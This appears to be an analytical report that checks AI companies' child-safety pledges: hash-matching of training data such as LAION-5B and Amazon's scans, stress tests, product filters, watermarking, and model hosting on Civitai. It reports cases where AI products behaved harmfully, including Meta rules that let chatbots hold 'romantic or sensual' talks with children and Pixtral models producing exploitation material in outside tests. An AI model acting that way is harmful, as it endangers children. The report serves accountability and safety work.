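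Companies also count different things under the same name. Invoke sent NCMEC one report for every prompt it flagged, 3,302 in all. Civitai flagged about a hundred times as many prompts but sent only 191 reports about images from its hosted models, because it waited for a human reviewer to confirm that an image was AIG-CSAM. Comparing the two companies by their reports to NCMEC would therefore make Invoke's problem look bigger.

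In October 2024, Civitai told Portnoff that since joining it had blocked over 400 attempts to upload models built to produce AIG-CSAM. Six months later the total was 380, although a cumulative total should never fall. Civitai had said in between that it was updating how it tracked these attempts, which may explain the difference, but the annual report does not include the earlier number.

Percentages need a description of the test behind them:

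- Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100 per cent of its datasets for CSAM and CSEM. In a footnote, Portnoff and Simpson explain that the figure refers to its filter for sexual content in general.
- Anthropic reported that it had stress-tested 100 per cent of its models. It gave no number of tests and no standard that a model had to meet.
- Metaphysic reported an accuracy of around 95 per cent for its detector of sexual content. If one file in a thousand is sexual, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9 per cent accurate, so this figure means little without precision and recall.

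Reports of finding no CSAM need the same care. Metaphysic found none in its data, which is plausible because its footage comes from film studios and its staff review each piece. Mistral AI also reported none among user-uploaded images, but it had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service and would not disclose how well its own classifiers work. Users may have uploaded no CSAM, or Mistral AI's tools may have missed it.

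Thorn's summary of the year hides even more because it combines the companies' figures. Thorn celebrates, among other successes, that companies blocked "hundreds of thousands of attempts" to generate harmful content. Only Civitai and Invoke gave a count of flagged prompts in the annual report, and Civitai's count is 99 per cent of their total. Other companies may have given Thorn figures that it did not publish, but based on the published figures, this achievement belongs almost entirely to one website, Civitai, which also has the second-longest list of gaps.

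### When a signatory changes hands

None of the nine promises covers what happens if a signatory closes or another company buys it. Thorn's reports page still named Invoke and Metaphysic among the committed companies on 27 August 2026, but it gives no information about who owns them or whether they still offer the same products. A checker has to find that out separately before treating either pledge as current.

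If a buyer keeps the company running, the company is still responsible for its pledge. If the buyer takes only the staff or the technology, the company that made the pledge may disappear, and the buyer has made no promise unless it signed the pledge itself or publicly adopts it. A buyer that has already signed should apply its own commitment to whatever it acquires. Microsoft's commitment, for example, covers its generative AI products in general, which would include any it bought.

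The consequences of a closure or sale also depend on the product. Invoke described two products to Thorn, a hosted service and open-source software that people run themselves. Closing the hosted service would end both its prompt monitoring and the use that needed monitoring. Copies of the open-source software could keep running on other people's computers, where Invoke already had no way to count violations. Metaphysic's main safeguard was that nobody outside the company could use its models. A new owner could remove that safeguard by offering the models to customers, which would make the tests that Metaphysic kept postponing much more important.

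Earlier verdicts should stay on the record with their dates. Years after a company closes should be marked "not applicable", because it can no longer keep or break a promise. A company that continues under a new owner still owes the public its reports.

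## Check the promise to keep abuse material out of training data

Outsiders can rarely check this promise because developers keep their training data private. The best-known exception is LAION-5B, a public dataset that several companies used to train image generators. Its makers had filtered it for abuse material, but a researcher who searched it in 2023 still found some.

### What a search of a public dataset found

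LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the open web, with their captions. The nonprofit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl's archive, and developers download the pictures from the links to train their models. Stability AI helped fund the dataset and used it for Stable Diffusion, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that Midjourney and Google have also disclosed training image models on parts of it. Stability AI and Google later signed the pledge.

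David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, searched the training dataset with hash matching and classifiers, and looked for pictures that closely resembled the matches. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances of abuse material, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The study found many hundreds of known abuse images, as well as new ones that were then verified. The researchers did not look at the images themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Thiel's team examined about 32 million entries and thought its count was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence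 of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, from which it had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with about 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, as well as Thiel's own (LAION, 2024).

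LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said that it refuted much larger estimates. The true number could be higher, because the bound applies only to material that these organisations already knew about, and because LAION used exact hashes, which change completely if someone resizes or re-saves a picture.

When a company says it checked its training data for abuse material, the value of that check depends heavily on which hash list it used. In LAION's clean-up of LAION-5B, the Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, while the IWF's list matched only 18. A developer who had checked the dataset against the IWF's list alone would have missed nearly all the entries the Canadian list caught.

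Second, a general filter for sexual content works fairly well, but not well enough on its own. LAION had scored every picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the overwhelming majority of the abuse images it matched scored above 0.99. Removing everything above 0.45 would cut only about 3 per cent of the dataset. But Thiel sent LAION the hashes of 92 images that scored below 0.95, and LAION concluded that filters alone "are not reliable enough".

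Thiel praised the clean-up but said distributors should now withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. It is hard to tell how many current models depend on LAION's data because, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers have become cautious about disclosing what they train on. Researchers found the abuse material in LAION's dataset because LAION had published it, and outsiders could not have run the same search on a private dataset.

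### Amazon's million reports

Among the signatories, Amazon has the best-documented search of its own data. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) cited the 2024 pledge and said it scans public web data for known CSAM before training on it. In 2025 the scan flagged 1,098,047 possible instances. Amazon said it had removed them all before training and reported them to NCMEC.

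The public learned most of this from a Bloomberg investigation in January 2026, which The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports contained almost nothing about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. She called the reports "inactionable", and without those details NCMEC could not get the images taken down and police could not look for the people behind them. Amazon funds NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which gave NCMEC some reason to keep quiet and makes its criticism more believable.

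Amazon gave two explanations. It said that it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives, and that it lacked the information for a useful report because the data came from third parties. It also told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about the missing information when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, and that it had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its other reports (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

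Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated CSAM, wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg published and later added a summary of the reply. According to her summary, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC said that it had learned of the false positives only the week before and that the reports included neither the file nor its hash.

Amazon's staff then reviewed the flagged images and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. They found that the other 1,093,671, or 99.6 per cent of the total, were false positives, which Amazon retracted.

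Hash matching can produce many false matches when it uses perceptual hashes. An exact hash finds only identical files, but a perceptual hash also finds pictures that look similar, which helps catch copies that someone has cropped or resized. The company chooses how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. A loose setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

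Amazon's scanner still correctly cleared nearly all the innocent pictures it checked. Amazon said in its report on 2025 that it had scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged at most about one innocent item in 1,800. But abuse images were so rare in the data that even this error rate produced 250 false alarms for every real find. A loose setting is reasonable for filtering training data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions has almost no effect on a developer. It is a bad setting for deciding what to report to the authorities unless someone checks the matches first.

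### Three verdicts on Amazon

Amazon's record differs on detecting, removing and reporting abuse material.

Amazon partly kept its promise to detect abuse material. NCMEC received its reports, which is outside evidence that Amazon scanned its data on a large scale. The scanner's loose setting also suggests that Amazon was trying hard not to miss known images. But the promise also covers new abuse images and the wider category of CSEM, and Amazon describes searching only for known CSAM. It told Bloomberg that about 99.97 per cent of the reports came from "non-proprietary training data", so it is unclear how thoroughly it scans the data it owns or licenses. Nobody outside Amazon has measured how much the scanner misses.

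Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon removed everything it flagged, as it claims, because only Amazon can see the data it trained on. The claim is plausible, since deleting a flagged file is easy and Amazon had no obvious reason to keep any. Amazon also says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM, but this is weak evidence, because a model can have abuse images in its training data without anyone noticing it produce one.

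**The reporting pledge was not kept in 2025 and was partly kept as of August 2026.** NCMEC told the Senate that police could act on none of Amazon's 1.1 million reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Among them were 4,376 reports of real abuse images, some of which may have stayed online for months because nobody knew where they were. Amazon could object that it did more than it promised, since the pledge requires companies to report "confirmed" CSAM and Amazon reported everything it suspected. US law also does not specify what a report must contain, as Grassley (2026) noted in a letter to NCMEC. Neither point changes the verdict, because reports are meant to let someone act.

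Amazon's explanation that it lacked the necessary information is also weaker than it first appeared. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. By April 2026 Amazon had found web addresses for confirmed images, "where available", and sent them to NCMEC. By August its staff were reviewing matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports included source addresses, file names and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had fixed much of the problem within seven months of Bloomberg's article, so it could probably have built a better system from the start.

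Like the other developers of image models, Amazon also promised to address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content. Neither its letter nor its 2025 report mentions this, so the verdict on that part is "cannot be told".

### What the other signatories say

No other signatory has published figures as detailed as Amazon's. The table combines what the others told Thorn for the annual report by Portnoff and Simpson, what some of them told Bloomberg, and Stability AI's own report.

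| Company | How it searches its data | What it discloses about the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Hash matching and classifiers, at several stages | "A number of instances" of CSAM in 2025, reported to NCMEC |
| OpenAI | Scans the data; no method given | Potential CSAM, reported to NCMEC; no number |
| Meta | Filters data, except from sources it trusts or that people have fully reviewed | Would not say whether it had found any |
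| Anthropic | General filter for sexual content on crawled images; hash matching still in preparation in spring 2025 | Has reported none from its training data |
| Stability AI | Classifiers for sexual content; hash lists on "a subset" of current data | None found |
| Mistral AI | Nudity filter; excludes some websites | "100%" of datasets audited |
| Metaphysic | People review all footage, which comes from film studios | None found |

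The table leaves out Microsoft, which gave Thorn only a link, and Civitai and Invoke, which said they had no training data.

Google describes the most complete search in the table, using hash matching for known images and classifiers for new ones. But it gives no error rates and doesn't say how much abuse material it found in its training data. It does report removing over a million web addresses from Google Search for CSAM in 2024, which it mentions because some of its training data comes from Search and benefits from the same protections. Those protections may well make the training data cleaner, but the figure only counts removals from Search.

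OpenAI answered Thorn on this promise in a single sentence, saying that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and also reduces its processing of personal data. When Bloomberg asked, OpenAI said that its scans had found potential CSAM, which it had reported. OpenAI could have included this useful information in the annual report or its own publications. The verdict for both Google and OpenAI is "cannot be told", though Google has given a checker much more to follow up.

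Meta does not filter data from a platform if it has evidence that the platform screens for CSAM by industry standards. Meta judges this by whether the platform's terms ban such material and whether the platform publicly says that it looks for and removes it. This exemption is a loophole because a platform can have good rules and real screening and still host abuse images. The abuse images in LAION-5B came partly from mainstream social media sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. Meta should scan data from exempt platforms too, since hash matching costs little compared with training a model. Meta's own description of its policy supports a verdict of "partly kept" at best.

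In May 2025, a year after Anthropic signed, its *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) said that the company was still "working to set up" hash matching for its training data and had only "begun" to use a general filter on images from the web. Yet Anthropic was already using hash matching on pictures that users uploaded, and had reported 859 of them to NCMEC. The admission is fairly credible because it is unflattering. The promise covers Anthropic even though its models did not produce images, so the company had at best partly kept it as of May 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic had told Bloomberg that it did search its training data and had reported nothing from it. A checker cannot tell whether the data was clean without knowing how Anthropic searched it.

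Stability AI also found nothing, but it did not say how much data it searched. It ran hash lists from Thorn's detection tool Safer and from the IWF on "a subset" of its current data. Thiel's 1,008 validated images among LAION-5B's 5.8 billion links amount to about 17 in every 100 million. If Stability AI checked 100 million unfiltered pictures from similar sources and found none, that would suggest its sources were much cleaner than LAION-5B or that its tools missed abuse images. If it checked one million, it would probably have found nothing even if its sources were as contaminated as LAION-5B and its tools worked. Stability AI may also have run its sexual-content filters first, which would have removed most abuse images before the hash check. The promise covers all of its training data, so checking a subset is partial compliance even if the result is accurate.

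### Why a nudity filter is not a CSAM check

The filter behind Mistral AI's "100%" figure removes all nudity. Mistral AI told Thorn that it does not analyse the removed content because it wants to limit its staff's exposure to disturbing material.

Judging by LAION's scores, a strict nudity filter would remove most known abuse images along with the legal pornography. It would also remove the adult sexual content that an image model could combine with innocent pictures of children. If the only aim were to stop a model from learning to produce abuse images, deleting all nudity might work better than deleting only the images on a hash list.

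But the filter cannot do everything the promise requires. It can miss CSEM in which the children are not nude, and CSAM that looks unlike other nude pictures, for example because its production quality is low. It also does not distinguish children from adults, so unless Mistral AI runs another check, it has no confirmed CSAM to report to NCMEC. An abuse image that the filter removes from the dataset stays on the website where Mistral AI's crawler found it. Mistral AI's own statement is the only evidence that the filter removes nudity. The promise to detect and remove is "partly kept" at best, and the verdict on reporting is "cannot be told".

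Metaphysic described a more targeted measure. It told Thorn that it uses detection tools to separate sexual content from pictures of children, but admitted that its tools for estimating age work less well than its tools for detecting sexual content. Google, Meta and OpenAI all make image generators, but none of them mentions separating the two kinds of content in its entry on this promise.

### How a thorough search can look worse

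Suppose two developers each collect a billion pictures from the same websites, and each collection contains 1,000 known abuse images. The first developer scans everything and finds 900. The second scans a tenth of its data and finds 90. After both remove what they found, the first has 100 abuse images left in its data and the second has 910. But if both publish only the number they found, the first seems to have ten times as much abuse material as the second.

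Amazon's reports went to NCMEC under a general "Generative AI" label, and for half a year many people took them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. Amazon says none of the reported material was AI-generated. Pfefferkorn thought the misunderstanding was unfair to a company that was trying to keep abuse material out of its models, and she partly blamed NCMEC's reporting form. She also criticized Amazon for sending NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst". Both criticisms seem right, though Amazon deserves credit for searching for the material.

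Other companies may also have found a lot of CSAM. Separately from Amazon's 1.1 million reports, NCMEC's 2025 figures include over 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data. That is nearly three times the number Amazon eventually confirmed, although NCMEC does not say how many of the 12,000 were false positives or which companies sent them. The figure is also hard to reconcile with McNulty's remark to Bloomberg that the other companies together had made just "a handful" of reports.

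The Senate inquiry did not clear this up. Grassley wrote to eight companies, of which only Amazon and Meta are signatories. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, which summarises the replies released in June 2026, Meta promised better location data and more context in its reports about users. The summary does not mention training data for any of the eight.

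David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that anyone who collects "a ton of the Internet" will get CSAM. If he is right, a developer that trains on web images and reports no finds should have to explain why, just as Amazon had to explain its million finds. The developer should give four numbers in its explanation, covering how many items it scanned, how many the scan flagged, how many flagged items human reviewers confirmed, and how many it reported with a source. Amazon has published exact figures for flagged and confirmed items, but has said only that it scanned "billions." Google has so far published none of the four numbers.

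## Check the promises to test models and guard products

Cleaning the training data lowers but does not eliminate the risk that a model can produce abuse material. The signatories therefore also promised to stress-test their models, catch abuse in their products and make AI-generated content recognisable. Outsiders can gather more evidence on these promises than on those about training data because they can use the finished products, although the law limits what they may test.

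### What the companies say about their tests

Google gave Thorn the most detailed account. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Google developed more than 19,000 adversarial prompts, requests written to make a model break its rules. In 2024 it evaluated more than 700,000 responses. This works out to about 37 responses per prompt, so Google presumably ran the prompts on several models or versions, as a company that tests consistently would.

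Google did not say how many of those responses were abusive. Given what it told Thorn, the testers could have found 70 responses that broke its rules (one in 10,000) or 7,000 (one in 100).

Passing every test would still leave some doubt. If 19,000 independent random tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 19,000, or 0.016 per cent. At that rate, a million abusive requests could produce about 160 abusive responses. Offenders' requests also differ from a random sample because offenders can keep trying after a refusal.

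Anthropic reported that it stress-tested 100 per cent of its models, though a company that tried a single prompt on each model could report the same figure. Its own child safety experts lead the tests, and it also commissions outside specialists. The signatories promised to act on their findings as well as to test. Anthropic said that it passes the results to the teams that train its models and run its safeguards, and that some results led it to update its classifiers and usage policy.

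Meta said it tests for child exploitation and "CSAM-adjacent" violations, and called its testing "highly effective" but gave no figures. OpenAI listed post-training, red teaming and safety models as its approach to stress testing across text, images, audio and video. Of these, only red teaming is a test, since post-training changes how a model behaves and safety models filter its inputs or outputs.

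A useful report would include the model version, the number and type of prompts, the definition of a failure, and the failure rate before and after any fixes. It would also give separate results for the model alone and the finished product, since a product's filters can hide a model's frequent failures. A company could publish all of this without revealing the prompts. Until Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI do so, the verdict on their stress testing is "cannot be told".

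### What outside tests add

The most specific outside evidence concerns Mistral AI. In May 2025, Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which respond in text to images and text, were 60 times more likely to produce child sexual exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Enkrypt AI sells safety testing and filtering, so it benefits when models look unsafe. Mistral told Euronews that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, was working with Thorn on testing and would examine the results.

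The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. "Sixty times" could mean 6 per cent against 0.1 per cent, or 60 per cent against 1 per cent, and the second would be much more alarming. Still, the same testers assessed all the models, so Enkrypt AI's commercial interest does not easily explain so large a difference between them.

The pledge covers this finding because the stress-testing promise includes CSEM, which can consist of text alone, and Mistral AI released both models after it signed. The company told Thorn that it ran automated CSEM evaluations on its text and multimodal models but had not yet brought in comprehensive external red teaming. Thorn published its report five months after Enkrypt AI's but recorded no gap on stress testing, because it looked only at the company's own answers.

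Mistral AI may have tested its models and missed the problem, or found it and fixed too little, so failing an outside test does not prove that the company skipped its own. But it promised to use its findings to make its models safer, and if Enkrypt AI's result is roughly right, it did not make them safe enough. "Partly kept" is the best verdict the evidence supports as of May 2025, and a second tester should repeat the comparison.

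Benchmarks run by a third party could routinely provide that kind of check. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, includes child sexual exploitation among its twelve hazard categories. Its first version covered text chatbots, so it could not show whether an image generator was safe. A checker also needs the score for child sexual exploitation specifically, because a model could do badly in that category and still earn a respectable overall grade.

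### What the products check

Companies can check what users upload to a generative product, what they ask it for and what it produces. The table shows what seven companies reported to Thorn for the year to April 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI sent only links. Metaphysic has people review everything.

| Company | Uploads | Prompts | Outputs | Count given to Thorn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
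| Anthropic | Hash matching; tools for new CSAM in preparation | Classifiers | Classifiers, on text | 859 uploads |
| Civitai | Its hosted models accept none | Keywords, classifiers and human review | Classifiers and human review | 338,292 prompts, 191 outputs |
| Google | Hash matching and classifiers | Classifiers | "Guardrails", with no method given | More than 600 uploads in 2024 |
| Invoke, hosted service | No check | Prompt monitoring | No check | 3,302 prompts |
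| Meta | Hash matching, mentioned only for its Llama API | Models trained to block them | Detection before users see the response | None |
| Mistral AI, hosted service | Its own classifiers | Its own classifiers | No check | 0 uploads; no figure for prompts |
| OpenAI | Hash matching, Thorn's classifier and its own | Its own classifiers | Thorn's tools and its own | None |

OpenAI described the most complete system. It also said people review every image and video its tools flag, including hash matches, which should spare NCMEC false positives like those Amazon sent.

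The missing output checks at Mistral AI and Invoke are serious because a prompt filter screens only the request, and a model can respond badly to a request that looked harmless. If a prompt filter stops 80 per cent of attempts and an output filter would stop 80 per cent of the rest, adding the output filter cuts the share that gets through from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. In practice the second filter helps less, since difficult cases may get past both. Thorn's gap analysis lists the omission for both companies, so the products promise is "partly kept" at best for each.

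Anthropic's count of 859 and Google's count of 600 aren't comparable, because they cover different periods and the companies have different numbers of users and image uploads. Both counts also come from hash matching, so they leave out new abuse images.

Civitai said it had shown users 1,691,460 prevention messages, which is exactly five times the 338,292 prompts it flagged. Civitai explained that it shows warnings at an earlier stage than it flags prompts. That accounts for the higher number, but the exact multiple suggests that Civitai calculated one figure from the other instead of counting both. Portnoff and Simpson's summary of the year lists "millions" of such messages among the successes, but Civitai's count is the only one in the annual report, and it is below two million.

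Anyone can open a product and check whether it gives users a way to report abuse. In their answers to Thorn, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described a way to do so. Meta's answer on this promise doesn't mention one, but a checker should look in Meta's apps before drawing any conclusion from that.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A filter can only enforce the rules its owner has chosen. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules permitted chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

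Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and that they were errors and inconsistent with its policies, which prohibit sexualising children. Meta also acknowledged that it had enforced its policies inconsistently.

The pledge applies less clearly here than to the Pixtral finding. Meta could argue that a chatbot's flirting with a child is neither grooming nor any other kind of CSEM, because the chatbot has no plan to abuse anyone. But the promise is to safeguard products from abusive "content and conduct", and Portnoff and Simpson list chatbots that engage sexually with children among the abusive tools that search engines should remove. The under-13 limit is also hard to defend, because the pledge protects older children too.

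Meta told Thorn that it had trained its models to identify and block prompts that sexualise children. That may be true, but for over a year after signing, Meta either had rules that allowed some of this behaviour or failed to notice that its staff had written them. Since Meta confirmed the document containing these rules, the evidence is strong enough to rate its promise to guard products "partly kept" as of August 2025.

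### OpenAI's reports to NCMEC

OpenAI gave Thorn no counts, but it has since published some. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
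| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold, but the content they covered rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025. A large part of the increase in reports therefore came from OpenAI putting less content in each one. Over the next year, both numbers rose by 69 per cent.

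The counts do not show how many people were involved. OpenAI said in its report for early 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports. It counts requests for CSAM as well as uploads, so its figure of 75,027 cannot be compared with Anthropic's 859 uploads. Google publishes its reports to NCMEC but, according to Briefly, does not say what share of them relate to AI.

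An increase in reports could come from more abuse, more users or better detection. The reports are still good evidence that OpenAI has a working detection system, because NCMEC receives them and could contradict the company, but they don't show how much the system misses.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its detection tool

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy document that it calls its Child Safety Blueprint, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). It has recommendations in three areas:

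- **State law.** States should cover AI-generated CSAM explicitly, as 45 already did by August 2025, make attempts to create it a crime, and protect companies that test their models in good faith.
- **Reports to NCMEC.** Companies should include the file, the prompt, the people involved and whether the material appears to be AI-generated.
- **Safeguards.** Companies should detect and refuse abusive requests, have people review serious cases and keep updating their defences.

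Most of this is sensible, and the advice on reporting would have prevented much of the trouble with Amazon's reports. But the blueprint mainly advises states and companies in general. It sets no deadlines or targets for OpenAI, so it adds little that a checker could hold the company to. Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, welcomed the blueprint in a foreword, but wrote that any voluntary framework depends on "the specificity of its commitments" and on companies' willingness to be held accountable.

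Josh Golin, who leads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, was harsher. In the group's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he called the proposals "half-measures" meant to quiet public outrage. OpenAI describes them in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* as a practical path to stronger protection, based on its work with NCMEC and the police.

The blueprint advises companies to bundle related files into one report per user or incident where feasible, because separate reports take up more of investigators' time. By its own figures, OpenAI still filed about one report for every piece of content in the first half of 2026. There may be a good reason, such as many users with a single file each, but OpenAI should explain it.

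The detection tool that OpenAI released in November 2026 is a more substantial step. It is a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has reviewed before, and vetted organisations can use it for free. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on images from its users the tool would flag 48 per cent fewer pictures for review than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones.

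That comparison leaves out the images both tools miss. If the old tool missed a third of the abuse images, the new one probably misses about a third too. To measure this on live traffic, OpenAI would have to review a sample of images that neither tool flagged.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it works and where it fails. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card as the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software that OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch, so it has an interest in the tool's success, but it also reports that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

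The most troubling result is that the classifier missed more abuse images of Black children than of other children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that its main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. The classifier was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abuse image if the child was Black. Rodriguez and colleagues, two of whom work at ROOST, praised OpenAI for disclosing this and said it should now find the cause and show improvement. They add that nobody can tell whether other companies' classifiers do better, because those companies publish no such figures.

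The image-generation company fal, an early user of the tool, said its reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video company invideo AI, another early user, said one flagged case in four led to a ban. These numbers depend on how common abuse is on each service and how strictly each company set the tool, so other companies may get different results.

OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT at the same time. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. The pledge covers these measures because the products promise includes "prevention efforts".

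The warnings raise a question about OpenAI's earlier policy. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company reports and bans any user who attempts to generate or upload CSAM or CSEM. Both policies may be in force, since looking for material is different from generating it, but a chatbot request may not fit clearly into either category. OpenAI should say how it classifies such requests, partly because the answer will affect its future report counts.

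OpenAI now has the best evidence of any signatory in the table on the promise to guard products. The right verdict is still "partly kept", because in OpenAI's own tests the new classifier missed many abuse images and protected some children much less well than others.

### Marking AI-made content

Police who find an abuse image need to know whether a real child is in danger. The signatories therefore promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, and to do so "with adversarial misuse in mind", meaning the method should work even when someone tries to defeat it.

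The simplest method is metadata, information that software stores in a file next to the picture, such as the date on a phone photograph. C2PA records are a standardised form of metadata. Metadata helps honest people label their work, but a file can lose it without any change to the picture. The promise was mainly about people who want to hide where an abuse image came from, and they have a strong reason to remove the metadata.

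All four companies with a gap analysis fall short on this promise. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic rely on metadata, and Mistral AI relies on the C2PA records of Black Forest Labs, which supplies its image generator. Thorn found that none had assessed how well its method withstands deliberate misuse. Invoke argued that its metadata is "relatively difficult for the average user" to remove because most photo viewers do not display it, but the promise is meant to guard against people who misuse the tools deliberately.

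Civitai and Invoke also reported that 100 per cent of the images made on their services carry metadata, but these figures apply to images when they are created. Police need to know how many still carry metadata when investigators find them, and that number could be close to zero.

The four companies have partly kept this promise. They committed to "deploying solutions to address adversarial misuse", and metadata alone is not such a solution. The weak wording about considering watermarking is a poor defence, because watermarking is only an example in that sentence. The qualifier "as technically feasible" doesn't excuse them much either, because other signatories already use stronger methods.

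Google requires its applications that generate pictures, video or sound to include a robust marker such as SynthID, its invisible watermark. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself, which makes it harder to remove than metadata. People do not notice it, but software can detect it. Meta added visible watermarks, invisible watermarks and metadata to pictures from Imagine, its first product to generate photorealistic images. It admitted that these markers may not withstand deliberate removal and said it was developing classifiers to recognise AI-made pictures even when they carry no mark.

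Neither company told Thorn how often its detector still recognises a picture after someone has cropped, compressed or edited it. The verdict for both is "cannot be told", though they are clearly ahead of companies that use only metadata. The promise did not apply to Anthropic that year because its models produced no images, video or audio.

Marks also help only when the generator's maker chooses to add them. Portnoff and Simpson found that adoption in open-source releases was "nearly zero", so many AI-made abuse images will never have carried a mark. For those, police need detection, which the promise accepts as an alternative to provenance. OpenAI's new classifier gives a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated, including images from other companies' models.

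Such a signal is an estimate, and if it is wrong, police could set aside a photograph of a real child. OpenAI's blueprint recommends that companies label material as confirmed or highly likely to be AI-generated, suspected, or unknown. A picture without a mark belongs under "unknown" until there is other evidence, because a missing mark does not show that it is a photograph.

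## Check the promises about hosting models and removing harmful tools

A company can filter prompts and outputs only while a model runs on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the company can't see the requests or block the results. After that, the main points of control are the sites that host models and the search engines, app stores and advertising networks that lead people to harmful tools. Three of the nine promises apply here: hosting models responsibly, giving other developers safety information, and removing tools built for abuse.

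It matters a great deal whether a hosting site checks a model before or after people can download it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 image models on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 per model. If Civitai removed a model with that many downloads after a complaint, hundreds of copies could still be in use.

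### Civitai's four reports

Civitai is the signatory for which hosting matters most. It had about 3 million registered users by November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). Wagner and Cetinić compiled a dataset of over 230,000 models from the site (2026, *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*). Users can run some of these on Civitai's servers, where Civitai can filter what they do, or download models and run them elsewhere.

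Civitai gave no figures for removed models in July 2024. Its later figures all count from April 2024, when it signed the pledge:

| What Civitai removed | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models built to produce AIG-CSAM | "5-10 per month" (estimate) | 183 | 258 |
| Models found capable of producing AIG-CSAM or CSEM | "5-10 per month" (estimate) | 198 | 282 |
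| Of those, models put back with mitigations | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Nudify tools | No figure | 4 | 19 |

The number of accounts Civitai had banned also rose, from 17,436 in January to 21,842 in April.

Under the October estimate, the total number of models built for abuse would have been 30 to 60 after six months, but three months later it was 183. Part of the jump probably came from a new daily check that searches Civitai's collection for other copies of models it has confirmed are harmful. Portnoff first described this check in January.

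The second table shows which measures Thorn listed as missing:

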